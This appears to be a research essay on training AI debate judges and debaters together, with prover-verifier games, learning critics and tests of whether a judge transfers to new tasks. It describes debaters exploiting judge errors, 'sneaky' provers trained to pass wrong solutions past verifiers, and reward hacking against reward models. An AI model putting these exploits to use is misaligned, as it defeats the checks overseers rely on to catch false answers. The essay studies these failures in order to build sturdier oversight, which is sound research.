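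These are worst cases, and the bounds for corrupted verdicts apply to debaters who cooperate to find the truth. Opposing debaters can do worse. In another constructed example, they make mistakes in half of all rounds even though every verdict is sound, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained improved despite an imperfect judge, so real training need not be this fragile. But debaters trained against a judge with a 1% error rate may be wrong more than 1% of the time. The danger is greatest when the judge's sound verdicts already depend heavily on which arguments the debaters choose, because a few errors can then erase the remaining signal.

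## Training judge and debaters together

Debaters that train long enough against a fixed judge tend to find its errors. One response is to keep training the judge on the debaters' latest speeches, so that a trick stops earning reward soon after it appears.

Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham included joint training of the judge and debaters in the debate plan they drafted in 2023 for Anthropic and New York University. Their plan leaves the debate format open, whereas some earlier versions of debate arranged the argument as a tree of claims and asked the judge to settle a single point in it. Debaters learn what convinces the judge, while the judge gets feedback on the true answers and learns which kinds of argument to believe. If claims without quotations turn out to be false more often, the judge should start to discount them, and the debaters should then start to quote. The judge can also leave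 a debate undecided when neither side has made a complete case.

Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the judge as a person but suggests that a language model is probably a good substitute during training.

### The 2023 experiment

Ansh Radhakrishnan tested a simplified version of the plan at Anthropic, using fine-tuned copies of Claude 2 and QuALITY questions with two answers each. Each side wrote one long opening argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The judge had to pick a side. Training repeated these steps:

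1. The debater model reads the story and writes one argument for answer A and one for answer B.
2. The judge reads the question, the answers and both arguments, and gives each answer a logit.
3. The argument for A earns a reward of z_A − z_B, and the argument for B earns z_B − z_A. Reinforcement learning updates the debater.
4. On a random fraction of questions, supervised fine-tuning also trains the judge to name the correct answer.
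5. On those same questions, a blind judge trains without seeing the arguments.

With logits of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, the argument for A earns +0.8 and the argument for B earns −0.8. (Anthropic also added a score from a model that rates text quality, but later found that it made little difference.)

This reward doesn't depend directly on the correct answer, which affects the debater only through the judge's training. The debater is also assigned its side, so it isn't trained to favor the correct one. Training the debater makes the judge's verdicts more accurate only if it improves arguments for correct answers more than arguments for incorrect ones.

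The models trained on 1,586 questions. This table gives their accuracy on 500 others.

| Training step | Judge (%) | Blind judge (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 10.7 |

The blind judge could memorise the training answers, but this didn't help it with new questions. The other judge's improvement must therefore have come from reading arguments. By step 50, that judge was 3.8 standard errors ahead of the blind judge.

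Bowman reports that the debaters also improved, gaining 100 Elo points, enough to win 64% of debates against the version they started from. The amount of text they quoted stayed roughly constant, so the judge's gain is unlikely to come from seeing more of the story. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the debaters nearly doubled the amount they quoted.

Judge accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' Elo. When one debater was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one had the right answer. The step-50 judge was notably less affected by this than the earlier judges, but still substantially affected.

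#### Better judge or better arguments

The judge's gain of 4.6 points is less certain than its lead over the blind judge. If each of the 500 questions counts once, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.731 × 0.269/500 + 0.777 × 0.223/500) = 0.027,

so the gain is about 1.7 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because all the judges answered the same questions and Anthropic pooled their verdicts over several debaters. But these results come from a single training run, and another run might have gone differently.

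Judge and debaters both changed during the run, but the way Anthropic calculated the accuracies suggests that the gain came from the judge. Anthropic measured each version of the judge on debates by all versions of the debater. If every judge read the same debates, the arguments can't explain the difference in accuracy between judges. The flat relationship between Elo and accuracy also suggests that stronger debaters contributed little. The main doubt is whether debaters that used best-of-N selected arguments using the judge under test. If they did, each judge read somewhat different arguments.

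But if the improvement came from the judge, the experiment provides little evidence about the value of training both models together, because a judge fine-tuned only on the original debater's arguments might have improved just as much.

A crossed evaluation would separate the judge's contribution to the gain from the debater's. Researchers would save both models at several points in training and test every saved judge with every saved debater on the same held-out questions. Suppose the starting judge scores 72% with the starting debater and 73% with the final one, while the final judge scores 76% and 79% with the same two debaters. Of the seven-point gain, four points come from changing the judge alone and one from changing the debater alone. The other two appear only when both change.

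Those two points might mean that the debater had learned to meet the judge's standards, as the plan intends, or that the judge had become familiar with that debater's style. Testing the judge on debaters from a separate run would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also needs a second judge, trained for equally long on the starting debater's arguments. If that judge did as well with the final debater as the jointly trained judge did, there would be no reason to update judge and debater together.

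### How joint training can fail

When the judge changes, the reward for a given speech changes too. If the judge's confidence in side A rises from 69% to 90% for the same argument, the logit difference rises from 0.8 to 2.2. The debater then learns from rewards that were partly out of date when it received them.

Memorisation makes this worse. Anthropic trained the judge on some of the same questions as the debater. Once a judge has memorised that the answer to a question is B, the side arguing for A gets a low reward whatever it writes, and the debater learns nothing from that question. Giving the judge and the debaters separate training questions avoids this.

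The judge and debaters can also cycle, each repeatedly adjusting to the other's changes. Let x be how much the judge trusts emphatic language, and let y be how much more of it the wrong side uses than the right side. Suppose the wrong side gains xy and the judge loses xy. In each training step, the wrong side increases y by ηx and the judge reduces x by ηy, where η is the step size.

If the judge initially favors emphasis, the wrong side learns to use more of it. The judge then learns to count emphasis against a debater, so the wrong side starts using less than the right side, and the judge learns to favor emphasis again. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the judge ignores emphasis and both sides use it equally. But with step size η, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from this point by √(1 + η²), so the models circle it at a growing distance. A hundred steps of size 0.1 increase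 the distance by 64%, while four hundred steps of size 0.025, which add up to the same total, increase it by only 13%.

Lowering the learning rate is a common precaution. Kenton and colleagues cut it by a factor of four in their debate runs for stability, even though their judge was frozen. They also checked for cycling by matching each proposer with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers kept improving for about the first 40% of training and critics for about the first 25%. After that, win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging, but it may not hold when the judge is also learning.

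Forgetting can cause the same kind of cycle. When debaters abandon a trick, it disappears from the new debates. If the judge trains only on those, later updates can undo what it learned about the trick, and the debaters can start using it again.

Finally, the judge can learn to ignore the debate. If the speeches contain no useful information, ignoring them is the judge's best policy. But then every speech earns the same reward, so the debaters have no reason to make them informative. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies this problem in a simpler game, where one model (the prover) always argues for "yes" and another (the verifier) decides whether to believe it. Neither model can do better by changing its behaviour alone. George and colleagues' failed attempt to train on debaters of mixed skill may have ended in a similar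 way.

A shrinking lead over the blind judge would be a warning of this. Anthropic's judge increased its lead by 4.8 points, but that is only 1.2 standard errors.

#### Which player should adapt to the other

Anil and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first and the verifier then adapts, the prover does best by revealing nothing, because the verifier would use any information to reject its false claims. If the verifier commits first, without having seen the particular question, then in every equilibrium the prover can always prove a true "yes" and can never get a false one accepted.

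In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the verifier learned to check it. False claims failed because there was no plus sign at that spot. Verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive, presumably because they had never needed to check anything.

This is an argument for choosing a debate judge by how well it does after the debaters have adapted to it, rather than on their current speeches. The result doesn't carry over exactly, because in a debate one side can gain by being informative when the other is not.

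### Alternating rounds

Training one player at a time is a practical way to approximate this. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with GPT-4-family models and school mathematics. A large prover wrote solutions, and a smaller verifier scored them one at a time. No model argued against a solution, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate.

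The prover played two roles. As the helpful prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, for wrong solutions that did. Each round had two phases:

1. Train a verifier from its original weights on solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover against it, also from its original weights.

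Only the collected solutions carried over from one round to the next. This addresses several of the problems above, because the reward stays fixed while the prover learns and old tricks remain in the verifier's training data. The two models also trained on separate halves of the problems, so the verifier couldn't memorise the answers to the prover's problems.

Training a new verifier from scratch takes more compute than updating the old one, but may work better. In the answer-pair experiments of Singh and colleagues, new judges did better than old ones that had been briefly updated.

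#### Did the verifiers become harder to fool?

Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps each prover needed to succeed. The number of steps generally rose over five rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

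Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the settings for each size, so other settings might avoid these problems. But if the explanation for the large verifier is right, a debate judge should probably not be a copy of the debater.

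They also trained a prover on the verifier's score alone, which is closer to debate training because the correct answers don't affect the prover's reward. They stopped each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, then added solutions from the whole round to the next verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit in this way, but they only sometimes became more robust to sneaky provers trained with the other rewards.

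The verifiers could also have learned to recognise which kind of prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. This would have worked almost as well, because most correct solutions came from helpful provers and most wrong ones from sneaky provers. A very small classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round. With one of the other rewards, the two provers remained easy to distinguish, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

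The same check would work for debate. One could train a small classifier to pick the honest side from the speeches without the question. If the classifier did well, the judge might be relying on style, and training the judge on more of those debates would probably reinforce that reliance.

#### People and the cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to check each of the helpful prover's solutions. People were more accurate on solutions from later rounds, and by the end the solutions were as easy to check as the initial model's and more often correct. Solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer became much harder to follow. Arguments that a small model can check may therefore also suit human judges, which matters if people will eventually do the judging. There is weaker evidence that people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions in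 later rounds. It comes from a pilot study in which people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

This clarity came with lower accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only for correctness. They avoided this loss by first training a solver for correctness, then training a separate model to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier could check, without changing the answers. Their solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, while their version of the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

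They ran two rounds and did not test the solutions on people or the verifier against separately trained attackers. Their experiment shows that the loss in accuracy is avoidable, but these limits mean it gives little evidence about robustness. The loss could arise when a proposer chooses its own answer and a judge that is still learning rewards explanations that are easy to follow, but it shouldn't arise when debaters argue for assigned answers.

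Kim and Lee also stored the outputs of earlier rounds, which makes them easy to reuse, but gave each round twice the weight of the one before. After five rounds, the first would supply 1/31, or 3%, of the verifier's training data, compared with 20% if all rounds counted equally. Recent debates are more relevant to the debater's current tricks, but such a small share may not stop the judge from forgetting old ones, and nobody has compared this weighting with an equal one.

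### Other evaluators that learn during training

More recent work has trained other kinds of evaluators along with the model they assess. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator together with a critic that names one likely error in each output. For a program, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. An external validator checks the claim, and the critic earns reward only if the error is real.

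This critic does part of a judge's work, because it decides what the validator will examine. When Wu and colleagues kept the critic frozen, the share of its tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned to avoid the errors the critic looked for. When the critic continued to learn, the share stayed above 39%. The generator's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the learning one. The two final scores differ by only about two problems.

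The results for writing short biographies were mixed. A slightly higher share of the generator's claims was correct with the frozen critic than with the learning one (0.825 against 0.817), but only because the generator wrote less, producing about 18 correct facts per biography instead of about 22. When random verdicts replaced the validator's, the share of correct claims fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Continued training therefore helps only if the feedback is reliable, which for a debate judge requires correct answers or very good human verdicts.

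*Cooper* (2025) applies a similar approach to reward models, which score answers without a debate. It updates the reward model and the policy together, using rule-based checks that are rarely wrong when they accept an answer, and reports that this reduces reward hacking.

Besides updating the evaluator, a team can penalise bad habits directly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model read the policy's outputs at intervals and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every output. In both clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before quality declined. The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. A team training debaters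 could likewise add a penalty for a new trick immediately and save the transcripts for the judge's next round of training.

Kenton and colleagues doubt that updating the evaluator will keep working as models become more capable. They expect debate to scale better because the critic improves along with the proposer. This is plausible, but their critic dominated the debate when they removed its word limit, so a stronger critic can also be a greater threat to the judge. The two approaches can be combined.

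### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained both players in a form of debate that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. In these arguments, a dishonest debater splits a claim into many parts and hides the flaw where it is hard to find. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the smaller claim whose estimate it judges least accurate, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check directly.

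Guan and Hou trained two copies of a 1B Llama model, one as the estimator and one as the prover, on QuALITY questions. Larger commercial models checked the final claims. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, and the prover after every fifth batch with GRPO.

Neither the estimator nor the prover made clear progress. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Versions with 3B and 8B parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B version, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story.

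Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the failure is structural and not just a result of model size. The prover received at most 20 updates in 100 iterations, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates shallow and the rewards noisy. Since the prover barely changed, the experiment can't show what happens when two capable players adapt to each other.

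It does show that good incentives are not enough if the models can't do the task. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator on a fixed set of claims until it is well calibrated before training the prover. They then recommend many estimator updates for each prover update. That seems sensible for a debate judge too. Anthropic's judge was already 73% accurate when joint training began, which may be one reason its experiment went better.

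### If the answers are known, why use a judge?

All the joint methods described here need correct answers or a reliable validator during training, so they again face the objection that one could train the model on those labels directly. Kenton and colleagues' results support this objection for mathematics, where direct training beat debate.

The gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much larger with direct training than with judge-based training. Kenton and colleagues could not explain the difference. The directly trained model may have partly fitted the training problems, but it was still the most accurate on new problems of the same kind.

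The best reply is still that the judge's training should help it judge other questions. Anthropic proposed testing this by training a judge and debaters together on several tasks with known answers, then freezing the judge and training a separate debater on a new task. This debater trains by self-play, with the frozen judge's verdicts as its only reward. The experimenters know the new task's answers but use them only to measure accuracy. If the judge has learned something general about arguments, its verdicts should become reliable as the new debater improves.

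Freezing the judge brings back the danger of judge hacking. If the judge's accuracy on the new task is low at the end of the debater's training, its skill may not have transferred, or the debater may have learned to exploit it. Measuring accuracy throughout training would distinguish these failures, because accuracy would be low from the start in the first case and would start high and then fall in the second.

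The results would need comparing with three other systems:

- An untrained judge, with its own debater trained in the same way.
- A blind judge trained on the original tasks.
- The debater's base model, trained directly on the answers to the original tasks and then asked the new questions without a debate.

The last comparison addresses the objection most directly. A capable model trained on known answers may also do well on new tasks. If it matched the judge's accuracy, the labels would have been just as useful without debate. Debate might still have an advantage where nobody can check the results, because a person could at least read the arguments behind an answer.

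The test would also need more questions than Anthropic used in 2023. With 500 questions and accuracy near 80%, the difference between two judges' scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Detecting a three-point difference at two standard errors would take about 1,400 questions, or fewer if the judges mostly agreed.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed version of this test, although Bowman listed transfer to other domains as a next step. Kirchner and colleagues used a single mathematics dataset and did not test their verifiers on other subjects. Arnesen and colleagues froze a trained judge and then trained new debaters against it, but used the same kind of reading questions. Liu and colleagues also froze their judges, then trained policies on new prompts from the same collection as the judges' training data.
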